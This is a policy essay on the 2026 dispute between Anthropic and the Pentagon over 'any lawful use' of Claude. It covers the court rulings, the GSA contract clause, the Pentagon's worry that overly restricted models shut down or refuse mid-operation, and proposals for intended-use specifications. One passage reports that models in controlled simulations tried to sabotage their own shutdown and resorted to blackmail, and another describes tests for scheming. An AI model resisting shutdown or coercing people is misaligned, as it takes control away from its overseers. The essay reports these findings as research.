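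The majority's practical fear was that an important operation could fail because of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly," in Katsas's words, quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The fear is reasonable in general, because Anthropic trains Claude on broad principles as well as specific prohibitions, such as a refusal to help make biological weapons, and nobody can be certain how a model will apply a broad principle in an untested situation.

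The evidence for the fear in this case looks weaker. Katsas's first two grounds concern limits that Anthropic trained into the model, but the two bans in dispute were only contract terms, according to the Northern District of California. The refusals that the government's lawyers kept raising in California occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was not using Claude Gov. Michael had already written that the existing terms allowed the use in the operation. That leaves the more general argument that a supplier with firm views about a model's proper use may train those views into the next version.

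The majority rejected the free speech claim because it found no causal link between Anthropic's speech and the Pentagon's action. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon kept expanding the relationship through 2024 and 2025. The Pentagon kept negotiating even after Amodei published an essay in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons, and acted only when the company finally rejected the clause. "The nub of this dispute was contractual," Katsas wrote, according to Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

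Lin used much of the same timeline to reach the opposite conclusion. She pointed out that Anthropic's contract position had also been the same for two years without trouble, and that private talks stayed polite and nearly succeeded even after the designation. Lin also considered the government's actions together, including a ban on unrelated business between Anthropic and military contractors, which the government conceded had no basis in statute. The D.C. Circuit considered only the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude from its own supply chain. A contract dispute explains that exclusion fairly well, but not the wider ban.

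On due process, the majority found it sufficient that the Pentagon notified Anthropic promptly and then let it contest the exclusion.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Reason, she concluded that the statute did not authorise the exclusion, so she did not reach the First Amendment question. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says she argued that Anthropic did fall within the statutory definition of a supply chain risk. That would have been a reason to join the majority, so its summary is probably missing a "not".

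For providers, the ruling matters most in deciding where to put their limits. The majority treated Claude's built-in restrictions as a reason for exclusion, so a provider that trained its models to refuse any task outside a stated list of uses would give the Pentagon more evidence of the same kind. An exclusion under the 2018 Act can cover subcontracts as well as direct contracts, so an excluded company can also lose its place in other companies' Pentagon products. The court did not have to decide whether Anthropic was right about Claude's reliability, or how it would treat a provider that accepted the clause and only warned about untested uses.

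### What remains in force

The two rulings can both be in effect for now because they concern different statutes. The D.C. Circuit's decision lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it. Lin's decision strikes down the other designation and blocks the President's government-wide order and Hegseth's ban on contractors' other dealings with Anthropic. The government had appealed Lin's preliminary injunction in April, but both sides asked the Ninth Circuit to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

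On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. In its petition, the company argues that the majority's reading gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without "any evidence of hostility or bad motive" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Anthropic also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required.

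Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the D.C. Circuit panel relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling even though Congress's own words pointed to different threats. The trade group CCIA, which had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain.

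By 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, but the disagreement between the two courts over Anthropic's speech gives the judges another reason to rehear it.

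### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. The Northern District of California recounts that Amodei dismissed the deal's "safety layer" as "safety theater" in a staff memo that the news site The Information later published. Amodei was writing about a rival that had just gained from Anthropic's loss, so his remark is weak evidence about OpenAI's terms.

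The Intercept, a US news site, obtained contract papers relating to what OpenAI agreed to. The most disputed wording concerns "minimal refusal rates". A refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines. A contract requiring a low rate would go further than "any lawful use", because it would govern how the model behaves as well as what the customer may ask of it. It would also address the concern that a model might decline a task during an operation, which later persuaded the D.C. Circuit.

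OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny agreeing to this wording. Contract documents can include proposals that one side never accepted, so the phrase is not good evidence of a binding term. Even a binding term would be little evidence that a model is fit for a task, because a model that never refuses to translate an intercepted message may still translate it wrongly.

### Forbidden uses and tested uses

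Neither Anthropic's usage policy nor the Pentagon's clause lists any task that Claude had passed a test for. In medical device law terms, Anthropic wrote exclusions but no indications for use.

Amodei tied the two exclusions to Claude's training and testing, but Lin's order, which describes the negotiations in detail, mentions no error rate or test result to support them. IDx, by contrast, could tell the FDA how many cases of eye disease its software missed. If Anthropic gave the Pentagon comparable figures for identifying military targets, the order does not include them.

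The best sign of validation in the case is the testing done before the Pentagon approves a new Claude model for operational use. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies give the model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of other models and of people. Anthropic does not run or supervise the tests. Lin's order does not include the tasks, pass marks or results, so an outsider cannot tell whether the tests would satisfy a device regulator or amount to a basic check.

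A provider could accept "any lawful use" and still publish a list of the tasks it has tested, with the results. Such a list would forbid nothing, so the Pentagon would have no refused term to object to. Neither court had to consider a provider like this, because Anthropic and the Pentagon had spent three months arguing over what Claude must not do.

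## The case for making providers declare and validate intended uses

Supporters of declared uses would require providers to list the tasks they have tested a model for before selling it to government, because the provider knows more about the model than any customer does.

### The provider's knowledge

A buyer learns little from trying a model a few times. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened its lawsuit against the Pentagon, explains that a model samples its answers from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different responses. An analyst may get a good translation one day and a bad one the next. The buyer needs a failure rate over many attempts, and the provider has usually run large tests before releasing a model.

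The provider may also know of failures that a buyer would not think to look for. Pistillo and Stix (2025) point out in *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* that models in controlled simulations have tried to sabotage their own shutdown and resorted to blackmail. Some of their evidence comes from Anthropic's own published report on Claude 4. A linguist checking an agency's translation tool would have no reason to test for blackmail. Pistillo and Stix add that outside researchers will probably never examine models built specially for government, because companies will not release them to the public.

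This argument supports a duty to disclose better than a duty to validate, since providers often know little about how agencies use their models. Providers also do not yet have a mature system for testing models for high-stakes national security uses, according to the Federation of American Scientists commentary *What exactly does “all lawful use” of AI mean?* (2026). Supporters can reply that a drug company doesn't know whether its compound works in patients either until it runs the trials the law requires.

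A declared use also gives the buyer something to test against. Under Pentagon testing guidance quoted by Pistillo and Stix, a reliable model should "dependably do well what it is designed to do". An agency's testers can look up what that means for a radar in its design documents. But a frontier model has no single design purpose, so without a declared use they have to decide for themselves what counts as doing well.

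The Pentagon accepted this reasoning for its own systems in 2020. One of its five AI ethics principles, as the CDAO words it, is that AI capabilities will have "explicit, well-defined uses" and be tested within those uses throughout their lives. The United States has endorsed the same measure for all militaries, in a list reproduced by the 315th Airlift Wing, an Air Force Reserve unit. But the principle binds the Pentagon, not its suppliers, and its standing is now uncertain. Heather Roff, its main author, told WBUR's *Why the Pentagon wants AI without guardrails* (2026) that staff still discussed responsible AI but were under pressure to deploy prototypes faster. She could not tell whether Hegseth's January strategy had rejected only the word "equitable", which names another of the principles, or more than that.

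A list of forbidden uses doesn't help a tester, because evidence for one permitted use does not carry over to another. In a medical example from *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026), evidence that a model can draft messages for a clinician to review does not establish that it can safely advise patients by itself. Anthropic's complaint says Claude Gov has "enhanced proficiency in critical languages", but names no language and gives no score. If a device maker advertised its product like that, the FDA could treat the phrase as evidence of intended use and ask for supporting data.

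### Proposals for documentation and proposals for proof

Morgan Plummer, of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, has made the most direct proposal for government contracts. In *A policy gap is threatening the Pentagon's AI innovation pipeline* (DefenseScoop, March 2026), Plummer asks Congress to order clear rules for military AI that would require AI companies to meet baseline safety and governance standards and "document intended use cases before operational integration". Plummer's main reason is predictability. Without clear rules, companies and officials have to negotiate the limits during a dispute, and younger firms may decide to avoid government work. Plummer does not ask for a test of each documented use.

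European law has required developers who release a general-purpose model to document it since August 2025, and the documents must include usage information for developers who build on the model, according to *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026). A developer can provide this information without showing that the model is fit for any one customer's task. Vincent (2026) reports in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that a Senate bill would direct the US defence secretary to create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. Reporting and voluntary guidance would not prove that a model is fit for a customer's task either.

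The safety lab Apollo Research, where Pistillo and Stix work, goes further. Apollo Research's *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025), the short brief that accompanies their memo, would allow only models that meet standards of reliability and governability into national security or other high-stakes work. (A governable model is one that its operators can disengage or shut down.)

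Under the memo's plan, an agency would write down acceptable failure rates before testing begins. The rates would be stricter for more sensitive uses and could be zero for some, such as warfighting. The agency would test the model first in a controlled environment, then in realistic settings, starting with low-stakes work such as document automation on unclassified material. If the model behaved worryingly, it would go back to controlled testing. Until new guidance arrives, Pistillo and Stix want the Pentagon to write the failure rates into its prototype agreements, the type of contract it used for its July 2025 awards. This would need no new legislation. A company whose model exceeded those rates would not get the production contract that can follow.

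Apollo's plan still differs from drug law in two ways. The agency would set the marks and run the tests, whereas a drug maker has to produce its own evidence. The tests would also mainly check for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, so a model could pass every test and still translate Farsi badly. Pistillo and Stix acknowledge that existing tests can reveal signs that a model is unreliable but can't guarantee that it is reliable. They suggest that the Pentagon could later require a "safety case" from the developer, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the model is unlikely to cause unacceptable harm in a specific setting. That would be closer to what a device maker submits.

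The full medical approach would combine Plummer's documents with Apollo's pass marks and make the company responsible for the evidence on each use. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, is an attempt at something similar in the industry where these rules began.

### Fitness and refusal in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's argument for its limits on Claude's use sounds like this position. A filing in its lawsuit, quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the company's usage policy as barring certain "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready". That description mostly fits the ban on lethal autonomous warfare but fits the ban on mass surveillance poorly.

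Anthropic's objection on weapons was about whether its models were fit for that use. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) accepted that fully autonomous weapons might be critical to national defence and said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make frontier models more reliable. The complaint likewise limits its claim to "at least at present". Better evidence could end this kind of objection, much as a trial in children could remove the gap in IDx's label.

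Its weakness is that, according to the complaint, Anthropic has never tested Claude for either use, so it was judging from what it knew of the model's general failings, without a measured failure rate. A drug maker cannot market a drug for a use without evidence, so by medical standards the lack of testing is reason enough for Anthropic to withhold its endorsement, but it is a weaker basis for telling a customer that the use will fail. Amodei's statement also doesn't specify how reliable the model would have to be for the ban to end.

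Amodei called using AI for surveillance "incompatible with democratic values", and the complaint says Anthropic is "unwilling" to allow it. The complaint mentions the risk of errors, but Amodei's main fear is that AI could combine scattered records, many of which the government can legally buy, into a full picture of anyone's life. A more accurate model would do this better, so good test results would strengthen the objection. The refusal is moral and political, and the complaint obscures this when it says that both restrictions "simply reflect" what Anthropic knows about Claude's limitations.

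Anthropic's general rules also mix moral refusals with judgements of fitness. Its *Usage Policy* bans spam and sexually explicit stories, which Claude is capable of writing well. *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, as it stood in December 2025, lists what the company considers before it relaxes the rules for a government customer. The first factor is the "assessment of the models' suitability for the proposed use cases", followed by the agency's legal authorities, the agency's willingness to keep talking to Anthropic, the safeguards in place and the degree of democratic oversight. Anthropic therefore already judges fitness for particular government uses, at least informally. It could publish those judgements as specifications, with the evidence, and leave its moral refusals in the contract for a customer to accept or reject.

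### A sample specification

Suppose an intelligence agency collects far more foreign-language documents than its analysts can read, and a company offers a tool that sorts them. The specification below is invented, including its numbers, and the company and the agency would have to settle the real ones.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Sort documents by their relevance to an analyst's written question into three queues: "read first", "read later" and "probably irrelevant". Give a one-sentence reason in English that points to a passage in the original. |
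| Users | Intelligence analysts who have passed a one-day course on the tool and can consult a linguist in the document's language. |
| Inputs | Typed Russian and Farsi documents of up to 20 pages. No handwriting, audio, poor scans or chat slang, and no related varieties such as Dari. |
| Excluded decisions | Deleting a document unread. Naming a person for a strike, an arrest, a watch list or a visa refusal. Quoting the tool's sentence in a report as a translation. |
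| Error limits | In each language, no more than 5 in 100 of the documents that belong in "read first" go to "probably irrelevant". No more than 1 in 100 reasons include something that is not in the document. |
| Test evidence | Results for each language, with confidence intervals, on documents that were not in the model's training data. Two linguists grade the documents without seeing the tool's answers. The same analysts also work without the tool, for comparison. |
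| Human review | An analyst reads every "read first" document, in the original or in full translation, before acting on it. A linguist checks a random 1% of the "probably irrelevant" queue each day. |
| Change rules | The specification covers one model version, one set of standing instructions and one host. The company retests after a change to any of them, or after a lasting shift in the documents coming in. Only the agency can suspend the tool; the company can only withdraw the specification. |
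| Reporting | The agency tells cleared company staff about serious harm within 30 days and sends the results of the daily checks each month. The company tells the agency within five days of any fault it finds elsewhere that could affect the sorting. |

Most of the fields come from medicine. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) recommends that validation specify the patients, setting, user, image acquisition method, output, operating threshold, existing workflow for comparison, and clinical action likely to follow. The comparison with the existing workflow matters a great deal for the sorting tool. If analysts working without the tool never open half of the documents, one that misses 5 in 100 important documents could be a large improvement.

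The 5% error limit is less reassuring at scale. If 10,000 documents arrive in a day and 200 of them belong in "read first", a tool that just meets the limit puts 10 of those 200 in the bottom queue. If that queue holds 8,000 documents, the linguist's daily check covers 80 of them and will find a missed document about once every ten days. The check can show over several months that the tool is getting worse, but it will catch few of the missed documents. An agency that needed to catch nearly all of them would have to set a stricter limit or pay for more linguists. A separate problem is how many test documents it takes to show that a tool meets even the 5% limit.

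The change rules are strict because a model that is better in general can still be worse at this job. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), which sketches a safety argument for civilian control of AI, warns that a model update or a new provider can invalidate a claim "even when benchmark scores improve". For example, a new version might read Farsi better but handle text about explosives more cautiously, and so place the most important documents lower in the queue.

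Only the agency can suspend the tool. This prevents the company from switching it off during an operation, a concern that was part of the Pentagon's complaint about Anthropic. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* recommends naming who has this power. It also warns that a limit recorded only in technical documents may have little effect on how people use the output. The tool itself should therefore reject Dari documents and have no delete button on the bottom queue.

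An integrator that builds the tool should sign the specification, because it chose the instructions and the interface. The provider would supply evidence on the underlying model and tell the integrator when that model changes. Device law divides the work in a similar way when a distributor sells a product for a new use.

### What companies disclose now

Providers already publish system cards and usage policies, which cover part of what an intended-use specification would. System cards accompany new models and describe their abilities and safety tests. They vary between companies, so the middle column below lists their typical contents. The last column describes Anthropic's general usage policy, which the company can adjust for government customers.

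| Field | System cards | Anthropic's usage policy |
|---|---|---|
| Task | General abilities, such as coding or reasoning | Names forbidden uses and certain high-risk ones |
| Users | Not usually specified | Applies to everyone; a "qualified person" must review high-risk advice and decisions |
| Inputs | The kinds the model accepts, such as text and images | Not covered |
| Excluded decisions | Not usually covered | Detailed, including weapons targeting and decisions to arrest or prosecute |
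| Error limits | Scores, but no rate that the company undertakes to meet | None |
| Test evidence | Often extensive, but about the model rather than a customer's system | None |
| Human review | Not usually covered | Required for high-risk recommendations, for instance on benefits or asylum |
| Change rules | A new card for a new model, with no ruling on older evidence | Anthropic updates the policy as technology and risks change |
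| Reporting | Not usually covered | Users can report inaccurate or harmful output |

System cards are strongest on test evidence, and usage policies are strongest on excluded decisions. A buyer who read both would know how the model does on general tests and what Anthropic forbids, but not how many important Farsi documents the sorting tool would miss. No provider could know that number without the agency's help, because it depends on the agency's documents.

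The usage policy comes closest to a specification in its rules on high-risk decisions. When a model recommends whether someone should get a benefit or asylum, a qualified person with the authority to change the recommendation has to review it. Anthropic exempts internal summaries and analysis that are not the final recommendation. A summary of an asylum interview could leave out the decisive fact without breaking the policy, as long as an official reviewed any resulting recommendation. The sorting tool would also be exempt from review, because its output is internal analysis. Anthropic's terms for government customers allow analysis of lawfully collected foreign intelligence, so the tool would probably be permitted even with no evidence that it works.

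Providers' safety frameworks describe how they will handle catastrophic risks rather than tasks like sorting documents, but they too state what the companies intend without showing that it works. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded 12 providers and gave very low marks for assurance processes, the measures that should keep people from losing control of a model. OpenAI had the highest mark, at 30%, and none of the 12 gave evidence that its measures met its own thresholds.

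### The secrecy objection

A published specification for the sorting tool would tell a foreign intelligence service that the tool reads Russian and Farsi, but that there is no evidence of how well it handles slang or Dari. Its officers could start writing in slang. This is a serious objection to publishing the specification, but the provider can still write one and keep it secret, just as armed forces test weapons and keep the results secret.

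Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) address a similar problem in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, which covers models that developers use inside their own companies. They weigh the benefits and risks of each disclosure and intend their framework for both public documents and private reports to regulators. An agency could likewise publish the general task and the excluded decisions and keep the languages and error rates in a classified annex.

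Outsiders could not check the annex, so someone with clearance, such as an inspector general or a congressional committee, would have to read it and be able to object. The secrecy argument is much weaker for civilian agencies. An asylum applicant's lawyer has good reason to ask how often a summarising tool leaves out important facts, and adversaries would gain little from the answer.

Agencies may also want to keep secrets from the company. An officer who reports that the tool missed a document may reveal what the agency was looking for. Cleared company staff could handle some of these reports, and Anthropic already had a Top Secret facility clearance. Some agencies will still refuse to share details, and may report only that an error occurred and in which language.

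### The cost objection

Validation costs money, and a large provider can spread the cost over more customers. A rule that required evidence for everything a model can do would therefore hurt small companies most. Requiring evidence only for declared uses is easier on them, because a small firm can declare just one. IDx was a small firm when it ran a 900-person trial for one use of one camera. An integrator with a good Farsi tool could likewise validate it for one use without providing evidence about computer code or logistics.

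Access is probably the larger barrier, because a new company without cleared staff or classified documents cannot run a realistic test, however much money it has. The agency could hold the test documents, run every bidder's tool on them and give each company its own results. This would help small firms and stop companies from choosing easy documents, but the agency would bear more of the cost.

Delay also carries risks. Hegseth's January memorandum stated that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in Tillipman 2026, *Military AI Policy by Contract*). Delaying a document-sorting tool for a few weeks of testing would do little harm, but in a war, with an enemy that changes its methods every month, a tool could be out of date before it passed. A reasonable rule would let commanders use an untested tool in an emergency, provided the company did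 not describe it as validated.

### The vagueness objection

A company that has to declare a use will be tempted to declare a broad one, such as "supports the analysis of text", which would cover the sorting tool and nearly everything else a language model does. The recent contracts are not reassuring, because the parties did not word even short bans clearly. Tillipman examines OpenAI's amended terms with the Pentagon, which bar "intentionally" using its system for domestic surveillance. If a wider search also produced information about Americans, officials could say that nobody had intended it.

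Anthropic's two bans are also unclear in scope. A Lawfare article points out that "mass surveillance" has no established meaning in American surveillance law and could include filming everyone who walks up to the Pentagon's door and checking their faces against those of known terrorists, which is legal. Roff told WBUR that it was unclear where Anthropic would draw the line between semi-autonomous and fully autonomous weapons, since no military wants a weapon that decides by itself to go to war.

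A vague declaration of intended use mostly helps the company, which can sell the model for more uses than it has tested, whereas a vague ban mostly helps the customer, who can do more than the provider meant to allow. Companies should therefore have to show results for every language and type of document they declare, so that broader claims require more testing. "Russian and Farsi typed documents" would then take far less testing to support than "foreign-language text". Someone also has to be able to reject a declaration that is too broad to test, as the FDA does with a device's label. Plummer's proposal has no such check because it asks only for documentation, and a company could satisfy it with a paragraph of generalities.

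Even when checked, a declaration of intended use will miss some of what people do with a system. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) argues that developers should make the intended use explicit but also consider unintended uses and foreseeable misuse. An analyst in a hurry will paste a Dari letter into a tool specified only for Farsi, so the developer should test that case even though the specification excludes it.

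The objection is hardest to answer for a general workspace such as GenAI.mil, where staff choose their own tasks. No company could validate them all, and a specification covering all of them would be meaningless. But a company could declare a handful of common tasks, publish or share its validation results for those, and mark every other use as untested. Staff could still try the model on other work, much as doctors can prescribe drugs off-label, but they would know when the company had no evidence that the model was suitable.

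## The case for letting the government make any lawful use

If a company marks most uses of its model as untested, someone still has to decide whether to try them. The Pentagon argues that the government should make that decision for every lawful use because officials, unlike the company, answer to voters, courts and Congress for what they do with a model.

### Who answers for the decision

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, is the fullest official statement of this position. In it he attributes public trust in the armed forces to "an unbroken chain of command and accountability", which runs from elections through civilian and military leaders to the people who carry out a mission. Commanders and agency heads remain responsible for keeping AI use within the law.

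If a strike kills the wrong people, Congress can summon the defence secretary, a court martial can try the officer, and voters can remove the government, but they cannot vote out the chief executive of an AI company. *AI and the Dangerous Fiction of 'All Lawful Use'* (Allison-Hope and Levine, 2026) rejects the Pentagon's conclusion but fairly presents its argument that the law, rather than the preferences of investors and founders, should decide how governments use a product, because governments have legal duties to their citizens and exist to serve the public.

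The argument does not depend on admiring the present administration. If one provider objected to nuclear deterrence and another to arming a particular ally, and each wrote its objection into its usage policy, what the army could do would depend on which company had won the contract. A president elected to do the opposite could not change either policy.

Anthropic accepts much of this. Amodei has said that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. The disagreement is over whether refusing to supply a tool for some purpose amounts to making the decision. Usually it does not, since a firm that declines to make landmines leaves the army free to buy them elsewhere. It comes closer when few firms can make the product. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, writes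 that the United States cannot replicate the technology it is buying or easily walk away from it. But Trump has ordered agencies to bring in advanced models from several suppliers quickly, and any one company's refusal will matter less if they succeed.

Accountability also requires that someone outside the chain of command can find out what happened, which is hard when much of the work is classified. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, thinks making commanders responsible is the right approach and notes that experts from both parties have argued for it for years, but doubts that anyone trusts this White House to carry it out.

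### When a supplier's limit meets a mission

SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, made the practical case on a podcast. He imagined a Chinese hypersonic missile that left the United States 90 seconds to respond. He argued that a human operator might not be able to make out the target by eye, but an automatic counterattack would carry little risk because it would happen in space against something already on its way. His other example was a laser that shoots down drones over a base while the soldiers sleep.

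Michael says Anthropic offered an exception for the missile and then another for a drone swarm. He decided that exceptions could not work because nobody could predict everything the military might use AI for over the next 20 years. Anthropic disputes parts of this account, but his general point is good. A list of forbidden uses will eventually forbid something neither side had in mind when they signed it, and an enemy can change its tactics in less time than the three months the talks took.

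The scenarios are weaker as arguments for using a frontier model. Some warships already have defences that can fire at incoming missiles automatically without a language model. Missile interception is also one of the easier military tasks to specify, because it has one kind of target and testers can measure the miss rate. Michael's examples are therefore arguments against a fixed ban on autonomous weapons, but they hardly weaken the case for an intended-use specification. A provider could add newly tested uses to a specification, as a drug maker adds an indication to a label.

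The government's lawyers also worried that a supplier might hide limits on how its model can be used. *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026) reports the argument James Harlow made for the government at the July hearing in California. Harlow said the military can take a rifle apart and check it against its specifications but cannot inspect a frontier model that way, so any update could contain a restriction that the Pentagon does not know about.

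Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, replied that every frontier company's models are opaque. This is a good defence of Anthropic, but it means Harlow's worry applies to every supplier. The Pentagon already tests new versions, and it could check them for refusals as well as errors, whoever made the model.

NSPM-11 tells agencies to make sure no company can block, disable or degrade a system they depend on, or materially modify it without the government's approval. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agencies can grant waivers of up to a year. The ban on unapproved changes would even help a company that declared its tested uses, since it would keep the tested version in service.

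### The military's own checks

The armed forces already have ways to control how their people use dangerous tools. Pentagon lawyers review a new weapon against the law of war before the department buys it. Rules of engagement tell forces when and against whom they may use force, and a commander can tighten them for a single operation. An officer who breaks them can face a court-martial. Anthropic, by contrast, could not see whether the Pentagon was following the company's usage policy. The military's rules also apply to every model, whichever company made it.

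Weapons reviews and rules of engagement suit some uses of AI better than others. Reviewing lawyers ask, among other things, whether a weapon's intended use would cause needless suffering, so they start from a statement of intended use, which a general-purpose model lacks. Software that summarises intercepts or suggests targets may not count as a weapon, in which case the lawyers may never review it. A commander can learn from the rules of engagement which targets are permissible, but not how often the model mistakes a bus for a missile launcher.

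NSPM-11 itself depends on the idea of an intended use. Agencies are to choose AI technologies "optimized for their intended use", and the memorandum defines reliability as the ability to perform as required "under given conditions", so someone has to specify those conditions. Trump gave intelligence and defence officials 120 days to submit standard AI testing methods, which may be classified. The government therefore objects to a company specifying uses in a way that binds the customer, not to specifying uses in general.

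### The Pentagon as a prescribing doctor

The best medical argument for the Pentagon's side is off-label prescribing. The law lets doctors prescribe drugs for unapproved uses because they are trained, know the case and are responsible for the result. The Pentagon can claim the same role for its commanders, who may know less about the model than its provider does but know the mission, the enemy and the consequences of doing nothing. Limiting commanders to the tested uses would be like limiting a cancer specialist to the label when no approved drug suits the patient.

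Officers and analysts train for years, as doctors do, but little of that training covers how language models fail. An imagery analyst knows what a missile launcher looks like but may not know that the same prompt can produce a different answer tomorrow. In NSPM-11, Trump ordered a national security AI curriculum within 120 days. The training gap is the easiest to close, although GenAI.mil is open to the entire workforce and a short course prepares people much less thoroughly than a medical residency does.

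Independence is a bigger problem. A hospital manager cannot normally order a doctor to prescribe a drug against the doctor's judgement. An officer must refuse a plainly unlawful order but is not free to refuse a lawful order to rely on a model the officer distrusts. Medicine also separates the FDA, which judges the evidence, from the doctor, who decides whether the drug suits the patient, whereas the Pentagon would buy, test, approve and use the model itself. It could come closer to the medical arrangement by giving a separate office the power to reject a model for a particular use.

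A harmed patient can sue, and a state board can take away the doctor's licence. Military punishment can be harsher, since it includes prison, but someone in the chain of command usually has to start the case. A family that loses someone to a mistaken strike abroad has almost no way to win damages in an American court.

The comparison with off-label prescribing is weakest on consent. A patient bears the risk of an off-label drug, but also stands to benefit from it and can refuse it. A person on a watch list bears the risk without the benefit or the right to refuse. The Pentagon can answer that no army asks its enemy to consent to a weapon, and that voters consent on the country's behalf. That is a fair answer for a war abroad but a poor one for surveillance at home, because voters cannot consent to a programme they have never heard of.

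Doctors often prescribe off-label on thin evidence, so it would be unfair to hold the Pentagon to a standard that medicine doesn't meet. But doctors publish case reports and trials, so hospitals can learn from a drug's failure elsewhere. A unit that finds a model misreading Farsi may tell nobody outside its command. A classified register of failures, open to every command, would be a reasonable substitute for medical journals.

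The Pentagon claims the doctor's role, but its officials have not acknowledged that off-label use depends on having a label. When doctors prescribe a drug off-label, its maker has already shown that it works for some other use, and they can read the warnings first. A commander who uses a frontier model to pick targets usually has no tested use to depart from. If the Pentagon wants a doctor's freedom, it has good reason to ask providers for the equivalent of a drug label.

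The parallel leaves open whether a maker may refuse a lawful government use on moral grounds. In 2016 the drug company Pfizer restricted the distribution of some of its drugs to keep prisons from using them in executions, which were legal in many states. States that still wanted to carry out executions had to look for other suppliers or methods.

### The civilian clause

The demand for every lawful use spread to civilian purchasing in March 2026, when the General Services Administration (GSA) published a draft contract clause that would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" while the contract lasted. It would have let an agency that bought a model to answer taxpayers' questions use it to choose people for audits without asking the supplier.

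Under GSA's draft *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a system also "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of a supplier's discretionary policies. The draft did not require suppliers to retrain their models, so a refusal learned in training would probably have been acceptable, while a filter added afterwards would not. Suppliers would also have had to provide, on request, existing documents on a system's known limitations and performance, a requirement close to a label.

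After industry objected, GSA published a narrower draft on 17 June. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), a law firm's analysis, quotes the new licence as "strictly limited to the specific purposes and scope of work" in the contract or order. Its summary no longer includes a ban on refusals.

The final clause took effect on 19 October. GSA issued it as a "class deviation", a departure from its own purchasing regulation that serves as policy until the agency withdraws it or makes it permanent through formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that officers may also add the clause to existing contracts. It describes the changes made since June and mentions none to the licence, so the narrower wording has probably survived. The government may suspend a model at any time, and the contractor must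 report any change that materially weakens the model's safeguards, performance or truthfulness within seven days.

The clause also overrides a contractor's conflicting policies and terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). A usage policy is therefore unlikely to block work that the contract covers, so a provider that objects to a use would have to keep it out of the contract's scope from the start.

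If the June wording survived, civilian purchasing is now about halfway to an intended-use specification. Each contract states the model's purpose, but the agency makes the final decision about what that purpose is, and nobody has to show that the model is fit for it. The change also suggests that a government can buy AI without demanding the right to every lawful use, although losing a model mid-task is less dangerous in most civilian offices than in a war.

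### Purchased data and the limits of "lawful"

The main objection to this position is that "lawful" is a weak limit when Congress wrote the law before the technology existed and the user writes some of the rules. Purchased data is the best example. The government usually needs a court's permission to make a phone company hand over a person's messages, but it can buy many other kinds of records.

*All Lawful Use*, a guest post on Astral Codex Ten by anonymous readers, explains that agencies may do bulk analysis of data they buy. The main exception it gives is certain phone location data, because of a 2018 Supreme Court decision. Even that exception is uncertain, since the case was about records the government had demanded rather than bought.

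Until recently, cost was a practical limit on this kind of analysis. An agency could search millions of messages for a dissident's name, but it could not pay people to read them all for veiled references. A language model can read them all. The guest post describes a hypothetical agency that combines such clues to give every citizen a "presumed loyalty" score, using only data it lawfully holds.

The post's contributors say they are not lawyers, though they consulted an expert in national security law. Michael's complaint that Anthropic "didn't want us to bulk-collect public information on people" supports them on the main point, since the Pentagon evidently considered such collection lawful and wanted to keep the option.

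The Pentagon can also change many of the rules that restrain it. Its directive on autonomous weapons, which NSPM-11 told Hegseth to update within 90 days, is Pentagon policy, not statute. Under a contract for "all lawful uses," the permitted uses will normally change with such rules. OpenAI's head of national security partnerships said the company meant the law as it stood at signing, but the expert the guest contributors consulted considered that reading highly unusual.

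Government lawyers can stretch statutes as well. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, a few Justice Department officials concluded in secret that the president could lawfully order the bulk collection of Americans' phone and internet records without warrants. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, ran the programme on that basis for years, and Congress did not end bulk collection of phone records until 2015.

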